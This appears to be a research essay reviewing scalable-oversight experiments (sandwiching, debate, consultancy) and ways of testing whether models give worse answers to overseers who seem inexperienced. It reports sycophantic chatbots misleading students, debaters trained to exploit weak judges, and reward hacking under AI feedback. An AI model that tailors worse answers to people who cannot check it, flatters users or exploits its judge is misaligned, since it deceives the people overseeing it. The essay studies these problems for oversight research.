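For a participant with a 75% chance of being right, five more messages would correspond to a drop to about 68% by the original estimate and 57% by the replication's. The extra messages may not have caused the drop, since people who are stuck keep asking, while those who already know the answer have little reason to. This explanation fits Recchia and colleagues' suggestion that participants deferred to the model only when unsure.

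Resets help distinguish this explanation from a perceived-overseer effect. A reset clears the model's impression of the participant, so resetting should help if that impression lowers accuracy. But in both MMLU datasets, participants who reset at least once were less likely to answer correctly. We would expect this if resetting, like sending more messages, is a sign of being stuck. The evidence is inconclusive, because resets could help somewhat and still be more common on hard questions.

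The QuALITY data are slightly stronger evidence against the effect. Participants sent four or five messages, usually in one unbroken conversation, and accuracy was not clearly lower in longer conversations. However, the five-minute limit restricted how long conversations could be, and signs of inexperience may matter less when the answer is in a text the model has just been given.

The existing data allow a better test. All four participants in each task answered the same questions with the assistant, so researchers could check whether the person who sent more messages about a given question was also more likely to get it wrong. This would control for differences in difficulty between questions, although one person may still find a question harder than another does. The regressions Recchia and colleagues report do not make this comparison.

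### Live chat and prewritten answers

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, participants chatted with a model, which could therefore adapt to them. In the second, everyone read the same prewritten answers. Comparing the two provides a rough control for a perceived-overseer effect, though the researchers did not design them for that purpose.

In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants chatted with GPT-3.5, according to the methods section and appendix, although the study's introduction says GPT-4. For each participant, the researchers chose three questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly and one it had answered incorrectly. The instructions recommended the questioning strategies that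 had seemed to work in 2022.

Participants who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who first read its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which is not significantly different from the model's score. Both groups tended to defer to the model, raising the probability they gave to its direct answer from 53% to 81% on average. They moved toward this answer even when it was wrong, though less strongly.

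The published numbers also show roughly where participants lost accuracy. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. To average 71% overall, they must have been right on about 82% of the other 576. So in about 100 conversations, the participant gave a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly.

These conversations are the best place in the existing data to look for a perceived-overseer effect. The model may have given the participant a worse answer than it gave the researchers, or the participant may have talked the model out of a correct answer or refused to believe one. The researchers closely read only the 72 successes, so we don't know how often each of these happened.

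Some of the 100 losses probably reflect unstable answers. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model itself had switched to the right answer. If a similar number of answers switched from right to wrong, they would account for about a fifth of the losses, regardless of who was asking. A perceived-overseer effect of four percentage points, about the largest that the better persona tests support for ordinary factual questions, would add about 30 more losses if participants accepted every wrong answer. Together, these causes would leave about half of the losses unexplained. This rough estimate suggests that participants' own decisions played a large part.

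In a further test, GPT-3.5 imitated each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions, writing both sides of the conversation. Its accuracy was 84.9% when it imitated one participant whose conversations had been particularly long, compared with 75% when it answered directly. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges gave the model more chances to reconsider. The best result out of 192 attempts is usually due partly to luck, but this one suggests that a non-expert's questions can also improve a model's answers.

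In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer that GPT-4 had written in advance, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. GPT-4 received nothing the participants wrote, so it could not treat some of them as more expert than others.

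GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them. Legal, medical and language experts reviewed the research questions for the answers GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only about 40% of these questions were likely to help a non-expert. Another ten people, who used the web but no AI, also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%.

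Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have found support for one of GPT-4's claims and taken it as support for the conclusion. Whatever the cause, non-experts can come to trust wrong answers that were not adapted to them.

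Participants in live chat averaged four points below the model, while the freelancers given prewritten answers finished one or two points below it. A perceived-overseer effect would produce a difference in this direction, but so would several other differences between the studies. The freelancers had three times as long per question, a stronger model and access to the web. People using the web alone reached 73%, so the freelancers would probably have come close to GPT-4's score whatever it had written. The contrast is therefore very weak evidence for the effect. The freelancers also failed to beat a model that could not adapt to them, so the same failure in live chat is not in itself a sign of the effect.

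### Novices who tell the model their mistakes

Mistaken beliefs can do much more damage in live chat if the model endorses them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two programs for training prediction models. Each program contained four planted errors. The students worked on one program with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic and on the other with a chatbot given no such instruction. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1.

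Bo and colleagues scored the repairs on a scale where 0% was the faulty program's performance and 100% was its performance with all four errors fixed. Students' repairs averaged 49% with the ordinary chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Results varied widely between students, but the difference between the chatbots is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

These chatbots received more information about their users than the models in the other experiments. Another model, which had the solutions, read each message, worked out what the student believed and told the chatbot about any misconceptions. Both chatbots received this information, so they had the same evidence that they were helping a novice, but only one had been instructed to agree. The experiment therefore measures how much harm sycophancy does, not how models treat novices by default. It also had no expert users for comparison.

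The harm depended largely on students stating their beliefs. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved similarly when people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". So in the main experiment, the researchers had students write down their theories about the errors and encouraged them to start from these. Students sent both chatbots similar proportions of messages containing misconceptions, so the difference in results was not due to worse questions. Someone who asks neutral questions, as many of the 2022 participants did, would give a sycophantic model less to agree with.

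The two chatbots also performed almost identically on MMLU questions. The sycophantic one scored 82% on college computer science and 95% on high school computer science, while the other scored 80% and 96%. They would have looked equally good in a model-alone baseline, even though novices achieved far more with one than with the other. So exam scores can fail to reflect a large difference in how well a model serves its users, whether from sycophancy or a perceived-overseer effect.

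Researchers also cannot rely on participants to notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. Seventeen of the 24 students identified no difference related to sycophancy, and on average the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. One student blamed their poor result with the sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions. This is a reason to be cautious about the participants' notes from 2022, because people who get worse answers may blame their own questions.

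Correct advice did not always help either. One student told the ordinary chatbot that the model could not be overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data) because it used only six features. The chatbot corrected this, but the student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot unreliable. Anyone looking only at the final program might conclude the chatbot had given bad advice.

### Assistants that remember the user

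A reset clears the model's impression of a participant only if the assistant keeps no other record. Many commercial assistants now carry information over from earlier chats. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to test how this affects what users learn. Small language models played students, and larger ones played teachers. The students asked about facts they did not know, stopped when they were satisfied, and then used the conversation to answer a final question.

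Some teachers also received excerpts from a user's past chats. Their students were less accurate than students of the same models without the excerpts, by an average of 10.5% (p = 0.016). This is weak evidence that a model's picture of its user can make its factual answers worse, because the two groups of teachers also received different instructions. The researchers told the ordinary teachers to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, and the personalized teachers to answer concisely, based on the chat history. The personalized teachers' students may have learned less simply because they received shorter explanations.

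The choice of questions also made a large drop more likely. Sun and colleagues picked questions on topics close to those in the user's past chats, but the chats did not contain the answers, so a teacher that followed the instruction to rely on the chat history would often go wrong. In a follow-up test, the researchers reduced the history's influence on the teacher's internal activations, which raised the students' accuracy by 7.0% on average. This suggests that the history itself caused some of the drop, unless the correction also weakened the effect of the instruction to be concise.

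The simulation did not vary expertise. Every student played the same curious middle school pupil, and the histories differed in what the user had talked about. Irrelevant material from old chats could mislead a model even if the model inferred nothing about the user. The result still matters for sandwiching experiments that use an assistant with memory. A participant who had asked for basic definitions a hundred times would begin the next question with a long record of inexperience, and a reset button might not remove it.

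### Non-experts who want a website

The participants in the experiments so far were looking for facts or errors in code, whereas the simulated users in Zhou and colleagues' experiment wanted a website. With two of the three models, free chat scored lower overall than a coding tool that received only the opening request. The table shows how much higher or lower free chat scored on each part of the requirements document, as a share of the intended requirements.

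| Part of the document | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product overview | +0.076 | +0.039 | +0.009 |
| Core functions | +0.160 | −0.060 | −0.062 |
| Non-functional requirements | +0.068 | −0.097 | −0.103 |
| Business rules | +0.033 | −0.002 | −0.068 |
| User experience | +0.093 | −0.095 | −0.085 |

With Claude and Gemini, free chat did slightly better on the overview and worse on everything else. The largest losses were in non-functional requirements, such as speed and security, which a layperson may not think to mention. A model that simplified its work for a novice would produce this pattern, but so would one that wrote down what the conversation had covered and left out standard items that the coding tool included by default. With GPT-5, free chat did better on every part, so the effect, if it exists, is not common to all models.

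The opening requests make a perceived-overseer effect a less plausible explanation for the losses. Zhou and colleagues wrote requests that a non-expert might make, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and gave the coding tools the same requests. Both conditions therefore began with a user who sounded like a layperson, so the effect could explain the losses only if it came from further signs of inexperience during the chat.

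The branching protocol gives another reason for doubt. Its "don't know" option can reveal inexperience more plainly than free chat, yet it produced better documents than free chat with all three models, and with GPT-5 the documents improved as users answered more questions. Any harm from looking inexperienced was smaller than the benefit of being asked the right questions. The simulated users had the full list of intended requirements, so much of the problem in free chat seems to have been that nobody drew it out of them.

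### Telling the explanations apart

These experiments differ in how much the participant's own words could affect the model's answer, which helps narrow down the causes of a failure. The table shows which causes are possible in each of three situations.

| Cause of the wrong final answer | Everyone reads the same prewritten answer | Participant asks an open question in their own words | Participant pastes in the full exam question first |
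|---|---|---|---|
| Participant leaves out facts the model needs | No | Yes | No |
| Model adopts a mistake the participant stated | No | No | No |
| Participant trusts a wrong answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question is hard for people and models alike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model gives an apparent novice a worse answer | No | Yes | Hardly |

Overtrust and difficult questions can cause failures in all three situations. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people failed even though the model could not adapt to them. Stated mistakes are fairly easy to identify in a transcript because the participant expresses the wrong belief before the model does.

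Incomplete questions and the perceived-overseer effect are much harder to separate. Both occur mainly when participants use their own words, and people who leave out important facts often also sound inexperienced. If a study finds that pasted questions get better answers than paraphrased ones, that result doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

In a plausible case of the effect, the participant's message would contain every necessary fact and express no opinion, and the model would still answer wrongly, although it had answered the same question correctly for the researchers. Such cases would also have to occur more often than the model's ordinary variation between attempts would produce. The conversation about the 1939 leadership experiment meets the first three conditions, but Bowman and colleagues do not report whether the model got that question right on the exam prompt. The roughly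 100 losses in the first study by Recchia and colleagues all meet the fourth, because the model had answered those questions correctly when asked directly. Reading those conversations would show how many meet the other three.

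## Are debate and other judge-based experiments protected from it?

In many debate and consultancy experiments, the judge reads what the models have written but never writes to them. The models therefore have no vocabulary, questions or mistakes from which to infer that a particular judge is a novice. Their information about the judge comes from the researchers' prompt. If that prompt is the same for every judge, a weak judge can't get worse arguments than a strong judge would. But a comparison between two protocols can still be misleading if they give the models different information about the judge.

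### What the models know about the judge

The published prompts contain little about the judge. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The prompt instructed each debater to persuade a judge, who would pick the winner after three rounds. It did not indicate the judge's education, expertise or beliefs, or whether the judge was a person or a model. The consultant's prompt was similar but used "he" for the judge, which suggests a person. Both prompts limited each turn to 100 words, which the researchers chose for debates to hold human readers' attention. A model might take such a limit as a sign that the reader wants something simple.

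Other formats imply more about the reader. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline in which two consultants argue separately for five rounds and the judge reads both. In the published example, one round is labelled "Address Skeptical Judge" and the last "Simple Explanation". The question was which intermediate result is needed to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7. In the last round, Claude Sonnet 4 explained the correct solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7, as a recipe. GPT-4o also used a cooking comparison, calling 3 + 3 the "seasoning", although its method never reached 24. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, sided with Claude. A format like this requires a simple explanation however capable the judge is, so it can't disadvantage weak judges in particular. But it may make this baseline better or worse than it would be if the consultants wrote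 for an expert.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a description of the judge matters by deliberately giving models a misleading one. They first recorded which side four models took on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. Before a debate or consultancy, they described to the model a judge who would probably disagree with it, then let it choose which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution might be told that its judge was vindictive and favored vigilante justice. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such persona and had instructions to be objective.

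When the prompt described the judge, the models tended to choose the judge's side over their own, and their choices differed significantly from those they made without a description (p < 0.0001). This may even have made them win less often, because they were more persuasive when they defended the view they had held beforehand. This is good evidence that a model can respond to a judge who exists only in its prompt. However, the descriptions varied the judge's opinions, not expertise, and the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not test whether accuracy falls.

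*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used questions that do have correct answers. In one part of the study, language models judged claims about COVID-19 while playing personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs. They were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about the judge's persona and 77.3% when they did not. Again, the personas did not isolate expertise, but this small difference suggests that debaters' knowledge of the judge need not reduce accuracy much.

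The two results are compatible because Carro's team let the models pick a side, while Rahman's team assigned one debater to each side. When researchers assign the sides, a debater's beliefs about the judge can change how well it argues but not which answer it argues for. If both debaters adapt to the same judge, their adaptations may also partly cancel out. Open consultancy has neither safeguard, because the model chooses its answer and has no opponent.

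### Judges who only read

Early results on debate varied with what the judge could see. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the judge could not read the story, though many of their debaters and consultants were people. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation. Kenton and colleagues found that year that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. The judges who could not read the story were limited by access to the text rather than by expertise, as were the QuALITY participants in the first sandwiching experiment.

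More recent experiments have given the judge the whole problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model solved a programming or logic problem and then defended its solution. In debate, a second copy of the model also criticized or endorsed the solution, while in consultancy the first copy argued alone. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge sent nothing to the debaters or the consultant. No model was assigned an answer to defend, so the baseline was open consultancy.

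The researchers scored judges from 0 to 100 by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two.

Elasky and colleagues then gave the finished transcripts for 976 programming problems to a larger judge, Qwen3.5-122B instead of Qwen3.5-35B. The score for consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score for debate rose only from 83.3 to 83.7, so debate's lead shrank from about 14 points to about 3. Both judges read the same transcripts, so the weaker judge's much lower score with consultancy can't have come from the consultant giving it worse arguments.

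A simpler prompt for the weaker judge, without the instructions to distrust the solver's defense and work through an example, had a similar effect. The judge's consultancy score rose to 77.4, and debate's lead fell from 14 points to about 7. So part of the original lead came from the judge's instructions.

The judge also seems to explain why debate failed in the two pairings where it did. When the judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, reached a correct verdict in consultancy, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic present, it did so in only 16% to 31% of cases, and otherwise mostly summarized what the debaters had written. The critic was also no better than this judge at recognizing correct solutions, so the judge had little to gain from it.

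Carro's 2026 study shows an even larger difference between judges of prewritten arguments. Carro and colleagues prepared 200 debates on subjects such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers and showed them to several model judges. GPT-5.2 chose the correct statement 84.9% of the time before reading the debates and 90.4% afterwards. Google's small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below chance. Neither judge could influence the debaters, so this contrast comes from how the two models read. A researcher who found such a gap in free chat might easily attribute it to the assistant giving the weaker overseer worse answers.

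### Cooperation instead of debate

Jiang and colleagues replaced the debate with a cooperative exchange they call disagreement resolution. Two strong models that gave different answers to an exam question compare their reasoning, identify where they disagree, and may change their answers. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge sees the result only after it ends. In the debate condition, each model has to defend its original answer throughout.

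They tested both protocols on questions where exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. Averaged over 12 combinations of models, judges and datasets, judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. For one pair of debaters, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, they also compared three judges, ranked by how well each did unaided. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher with disagreement resolution than with debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower for the stronger ones. Each average covers only 367 questions, so the two lower results could easily be due to chance.

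The judge could not have caused this pattern by changing what the models wrote, because it played no part in their discussion. With disagreement resolution, it also had little to decide, because the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. A stronger judge therefore had little chance to do better, whereas in a debate it could use the competing arguments. The judge nearly always accepted the models' shared answer even when it was wrong.

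The comparison between the protocols is less secure than the comparison between judges. In disagreement resolution, each model is told that it is an expert with a doctorate reviewing another consultant's solution, and its prompt does not mention a judge. Debaters argue to persuade a judge. The two groups of models therefore write for different readers, and they also differ in their goals and in how freely they can change their answers. Jiang and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear whether the change of reader accounts for any of the 12.9-point advantage.

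The researchers did test whether sycophancy between the models affects the judge's accuracy. On 126 questions, they told one model either to seek agreement or to avoid flattery and focus on the truth. Without these instructions, the judge was right on 85 questions. It was right on 86 when GPT-4o was told to seek agreement and 84 when GPT-4o was told to avoid flattery. For Claude, the figures were 85 and 86. At least in this protocol, the instructions made almost no difference to accuracy. The researchers did not run the same test with a description of a novice judge.

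### Judges who ask questions

Some protocols let the judge question the models between rounds, so the models get much the same evidence about the judge as they would in free chat. In the human part of Rahman's study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were skeptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could question it in both debate and consultancy. The researchers assigned the consultant the false side about half the time.

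Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The judge asked questions in both protocols, so hiding the judge in one of them can't explain the 10-point difference in final accuracy. The consultant's assigned side is a simpler explanation. Judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and only about 37% when it defended a falsehood (calculated by combining the published figures). They mostly followed the consultant, whereas in a debate someone always argued for the truth.

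A perceived-overseer effect could still harm debate less than consultancy, even though both are equally exposed to it. If a debater exploits a judge's ignorance, its opponent can point this out, but a consultant has no opponent. Debate might therefore do better partly because it limits this harm. That would count as a benefit of debate, but these results don't show how large it is.

The comparison in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is less even. Judges in the debate condition read prewritten transcripts, while those in consultancy questioned Claude between its arguments. Claude could therefore learn about the judges only in consultancy, from their questions. The researchers asked all the judges beforehand which of two statements they believed, and recruited roughly equal numbers with correct and incorrect beliefs about the general topic, but did not tell Claude about these beliefs.

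| Human judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 92 | 80 |
| Correct beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58% to 68% | 57% to 73% |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the difference in final accuracy between the two groups is only 8.9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8, so it could be chance. Among people who had a correct answer, 11% gave it up after a debate and 44% after consultancy, which is a much clearer difference. Consultancy corrected wrong answers at least as often as debate did. Debate's advantage in this experiment was therefore mainly that it led fewer people to abandon correct answers.

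We would expect this if unopposed consultants argued people out of correct beliefs. The experiment can't rule out that Claude also argued differently after reading a judge's questions. But Claude had to defend its assigned statement whatever it thought of the judge, so the questions could affect only the quality of its arguments.

Another small piece of evidence is a preliminary test in which Elasky and colleagues let a model judge question the debaters between rounds. They found no significant effect on accuracy, so they dropped the questions from their main experiments. The benefit of asking questions could have offset the harm from worse answers, and a model's questions probably reveal less inexperience than a novice's. Still, the result gives no sign that questioning the debaters does serious harm.

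Live questioning can also be safe if the judge's decision depends on checks that the model cannot influence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of an organizer who checks a conference schedule against fixed records. Suppose a model claims that the schedule meets all 100 requirements, but it violates 10 of them. Each time the organizer picks a requirement at random and checks it correctly, the chance of finding a violation is 10%. After 29 such checks, the chance of having found none is below 5%. These chances don't depend on whether the model takes the organizer for an expert or a novice.

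The paper proves a general limit of this kind on how often the person accepts false claims, even if the model adapts its strategy to the dialogue and the person sometimes makes mistakes. The limit holds only if the task comes with known bounds on how often a check can miss a false claim and how often the person can make a mistake in carrying it out. True claims are less protected because the proof for them also requires the model to answer each question adequately. A model that gave poor answers to people who seemed to be novices could therefore cause them to reject more error-free schedules.

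### Debaters who have adapted to a judge

Even if no prompt describes the judge and the judge writes nothing, the arguments can depend on who the judge is. Suppose a debater writes several drafts and a weak judge picks the one it finds most convincing. If that judge prefers confident claims to careful ones, the debate will contain more confident claims, although the debater has learned nothing about the judge. Training on the judge's decisions also changes the debater itself, which learns to write the kinds of arguments that have won before.

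Jiang and colleagues tried the first method with disagreement resolution. Each time GPT-4o wrote to its partner, it produced one, two or four candidate messages, and the partner chose the most persuasive without checking whether it was true. The judge was right on 85 of 126 questions with one candidate, 90 with two and 89 with four. When Claude wrote the candidates, the scores were 85, 87 and 84. Selecting for persuasiveness did not clearly reduce the judge's accuracy, but a strong model chose the messages, so they were not tailored to a weak reader.

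According to Carro and colleagues, L. Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that using reinforcement learning to train debaters against a weaker judge raised accuracy on math problems, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that debate training led to less exploitation than standard training on an AI judge's feedback. This makes debate more promising than rewarding a single model's answers, but the judge's weaknesses can still affect what debaters learn.

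If the trained debater argues the same way for everyone, this is not a perceived-overseer effect, but it can still distort results. Giving the finished transcripts to a stronger judge would not reveal the distortion, because the weaker judge would already have shaped the arguments. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results because they studied whether a weak judge's verdicts would be accurate enough to use as rewards, without training any model on those verdicts.

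### Which comparisons are protected

Whether a comparison is protected depends on what the models learn about the judge in each condition. The table covers experiments that did not train the debaters against the judge.

| Comparison | What the models learn about the judge | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker and stronger judges of the same transcripts (Elasky and colleagues) | Nothing from either judge | Yes |
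| Different model judges of prewritten debates (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | Nothing from any judge | Yes |
| Debate and open consultancy (Elasky and colleagues) | Nothing from the judge in either | Yes, if the prompts describe the judge alike |
| Disagreement resolution and debate (Jiang and colleagues) | Nothing from the judge, but only debaters write to persuade one | Not from the difference in prompts |
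| Debate and consultancy with human judges (Rahman and colleagues) | The judge's questions in both | Partly |
| Debate and consultancy with human judges (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | The judge's questions in consultancy only | No |

Sandwiching studies that compare free chat with a prewritten debate would belong in the last row.

The unprotected comparison in the last row is probably close to right, because debate also did better in comparisons with more protection. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher with debate than with consultancy when only the consultant saw the judge's questions, and about 10 points higher in Rahman's study, where the models saw them in both protocols. The studies used different questions and models, so the similarity may be partly luck. When the models saw nothing from the judge, debate still clearly beat consultancy in three of Elasky's five pairings. Debate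 can therefore beat consultancy even when the models see equally much of the judge's writing in both protocols. The same can't be assumed for a comparison with free chat, where the model chooses its own answer after reading everything the overseer has written.

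## Which designs control for the effect, and when should it be left in?

Researchers need the model to have the same impression of the overseer in free chat and debate if they want to compare the two fairly. If they instead want to predict how a model will treat people who can't check its answers, they need to let it form whatever impression it would form in practice. They should therefore decide which question they are asking before they choose a design.

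### Remove the effect or measure it?

Removing the effect makes it easier to tell why a protocol works, and therefore whether a developer needs a second model or only software that rewrites users' messages. A result obtained without the effect may also stay valid longer. Yousefi and colleagues point out that a company can change a commercial model's behavior with any update, without telling users. The way a model treats beginners could therefore change much faster than people's ability to judge an argument.

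The argument for leaving the effect in is that scalable oversight is meant for questions on which people can't check the model, and the model may answer those people worse. Suppose a model gets 57% of questions right for people who seem expert and 45% for people who don't. An experiment that disguises novices as experts would test the protocol at 57% accuracy, and the protocol might pass. Novices who later used it without the disguise would be supervising a model that is right 45% of the time.

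A developer could also build the disguise into the product. If software rewrites every user's messages, an experiment with the same software is the right test for current models, provided the disguise works. This argument is less convincing for a model that knows more than any expert, because the model could tell from the subject of the question that nobody can check the answer, however the overseer writes. How today's models treat novices may then be the best available evidence of how a stronger model would treat everyone, and an experiment that removes the effect discards this evidence.

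The evidence is limited, though. The differences in current models look more like well-meant tailoring than exploitation, and a small difference in a helpful model is a poor guide to what a model with other aims would do. Measuring the difference is still useful, but researchers should interpret the results with these limits in mind.

One study can often serve both aims. Researchers can let participants write freely, report their accuracy as the estimate for real use, and use the recorded messages to work out how much the model's perception of the overseer affected that accuracy. They need stricter control to conclude that one protocol is better than another.

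### Hiding the participant from the model

The simplest control is to generate the model's answers in advance. Researchers send each question to the model in a fixed form, save the answer and show it to every participant. Participants can look things up but can't write to the model. If one group then does better than another, the reason must be what its members know, how they judge the answer or what other help they received.

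The second study by Recchia and colleagues shows the benefit of giving both groups the same model answers. In its first wave, people who received research questions along with GPT-4's answers scored 72%, while people who received only the answers scored 74% (p = 0.027). In the second wave, which had different instructions and better incentives, the group with research questions scored 75% and the other group 74%. The difference in the first wave may be chance or a real drawback of the research questions, but it can't have come from GPT-4 giving one group worse answers.

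This control also prevents participants from questioning the model, which is much of what free chat is supposed to test. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues found little difference between consultancy with and without questions from the judge. But the consultants in that study had to defend an assigned answer, whereas in free chat a participant's questions could lead the model to choose a different one.

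Prewritten answers also have a perceived overseer, whoever the researchers' prompt suggests. Researchers could use this to measure the effect by generating one set of answers from an exam prompt and another from the same questions in a beginner's wording, then giving each set to half of the participants. Alternatively, one person could chat with the model, then a novice and an expert could each read the finished conversation and answer the question. Both would be judging identical text, although the expert may be frustrated by someone else's questions to the model.

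In a relay design, participants still ask their own questions, but a second model rewrites each message in plain, standard wording. The supervised model receives only the rewritten version, without the participant's spelling, slang or dialect. Its reply goes back to the participant unchanged.

The rewriting model may improve the content of the questions as well as their style. In the 2022 experiment, one participant mistook a land deed for a will. A rewriting model that corrected "will" to "deed" would supply legal knowledge that the participant lacked. If accuracy then rose, we couldn't tell whether the answering model did better because the participant sounded more educated or because the question was better.

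Researchers can reduce this problem by having the relay rewrite everyone's messages, instead of comparing rewritten messages with originals. The relay would use neutral wording for half of the participants and imitate a beginner for the other half. Researchers would tell it to keep every fact, mistake and omission in both cases, and people who don't know the purpose of the study could check a sample for changes in content.

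Even a perfect relay removes only the signs of inexperience in a participant's style. The signs in what they ask about remain, and these may be more informative. For example, someone who asks what a negative covenant is will seem new to property law however well the relay words the question.

### Crossing real and displayed expertise

A crossed design separates what participants know from how they sound to the model. Researchers recruit novices and experts, then randomly assign half of each group to sound like novices and the other half like experts. A relay rewords their messages where necessary. All four groups discuss the same questions with the same model, and the researchers record both the model's answer and the participant's final choice.

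The table below gives a hypothetical example, using the earlier formula for team accuracy. Novices know 43% of the answers, as before, and experts are assumed to know 80%. The model is right 57.2% of the time for people who sound like experts and four percentage points less often for people who sound like novices.

| Participants | Sound expert | Sound like novices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
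| Novices | 75.6% | 73.3% | 2.3 points |
| Experts | 91.4% | 90.6% | 0.8 points |

The differences within each row come only from how participants sound, and they are much smaller than the differences between rows, which come from what participants know. Experts lose less from the model's worse answers because they rely on the model less. The formula doesn't include the possibility that experts notice the worse answers and ask again, which a real experiment could show.

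Some combinations of question and wording will be unusual. A very basic question in a specialist's vocabulary sounds like neither a novice nor a specialist, and models sometimes answer badly when a question doesn't suit the person asking. Novices who sound expert may also get replies they can't follow. Their final accuracy would then fall even if the model's accuracy rose, so researchers need to measure both.

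### How many answers would an experiment need?

The effect may be too small to find in an ordinary experiment with people. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 75.6% and 73.3%, at the usual 5% significance level. If every answer is independent, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

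where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. With 0.756 and 0.733, *n* is about 5,600. Bowman and colleagues had 400 answers per condition, from four people answering 100 questions each. Two groups of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8.6 points. To cause such a difference under the same formula, the model would have to be about 15 points less accurate for novices.

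Collecting 5,600 answers per group would also be expensive. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues paid each participant £18.16 for a session that included four questions, a tutorial and some reasoning tests. At that rate, the two groups would cost about £51,000.

Real answers are not independent, which can raise or lower the number needed. Some people are better overseers than others, so 100 answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of 100 people. But giving everyone the same questions can lower the number needed, because no participant gets a harder set than another. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, everyone answered the same 48 questions, and accuracy varied little between people, with a standard deviation of 6 points in one group and 4 in the other. With the same variation, about 77 people, or 3,700 answers, per group would be enough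 to detect a 2.3-point difference. The result would apply only to those 48 questions, though, and accuracy might vary more in live chat.

A crossed design needs far more data to show that the effect is larger for novices than for experts. In the example, novices lose 1.5 points more than experts, and detecting that difference would take about 19,000 independent answers in each of the four groups. The design is more realistic for large effects, such as when a model refuses to answer patients but answers doctors.

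### Replaying recorded conversations

A replay test needs no new participants. Researchers take a recorded conversation, up to and including a message in which the participant asks for the answer. They then make a second version in which they change only the cues to the participant's identity, for instance by replacing casual wording with technical wording or adding a line about the participant's job. The model writes a new reply to each version, preferably several times, and the researchers check the replies against the answer key.

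This requires much less data, partly because the test measures the model's accuracy directly. In the example, the model's accuracy differs by four points, while participants' accuracy differs by only 2.3. The test also compares two copies of each message. If one copy led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one for 10% of messages, about 490 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a four-point effect. At 20%, it would take about 980. The first study by Recchia and colleagues produced 768 conversations, so existing data may be nearly enough.

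OpenAI has used a similar method on a much larger scale to predict how new models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and then estimated how often that model would misbehave in real use. A test of the perceived-overseer effect would vary the cues instead of the model.

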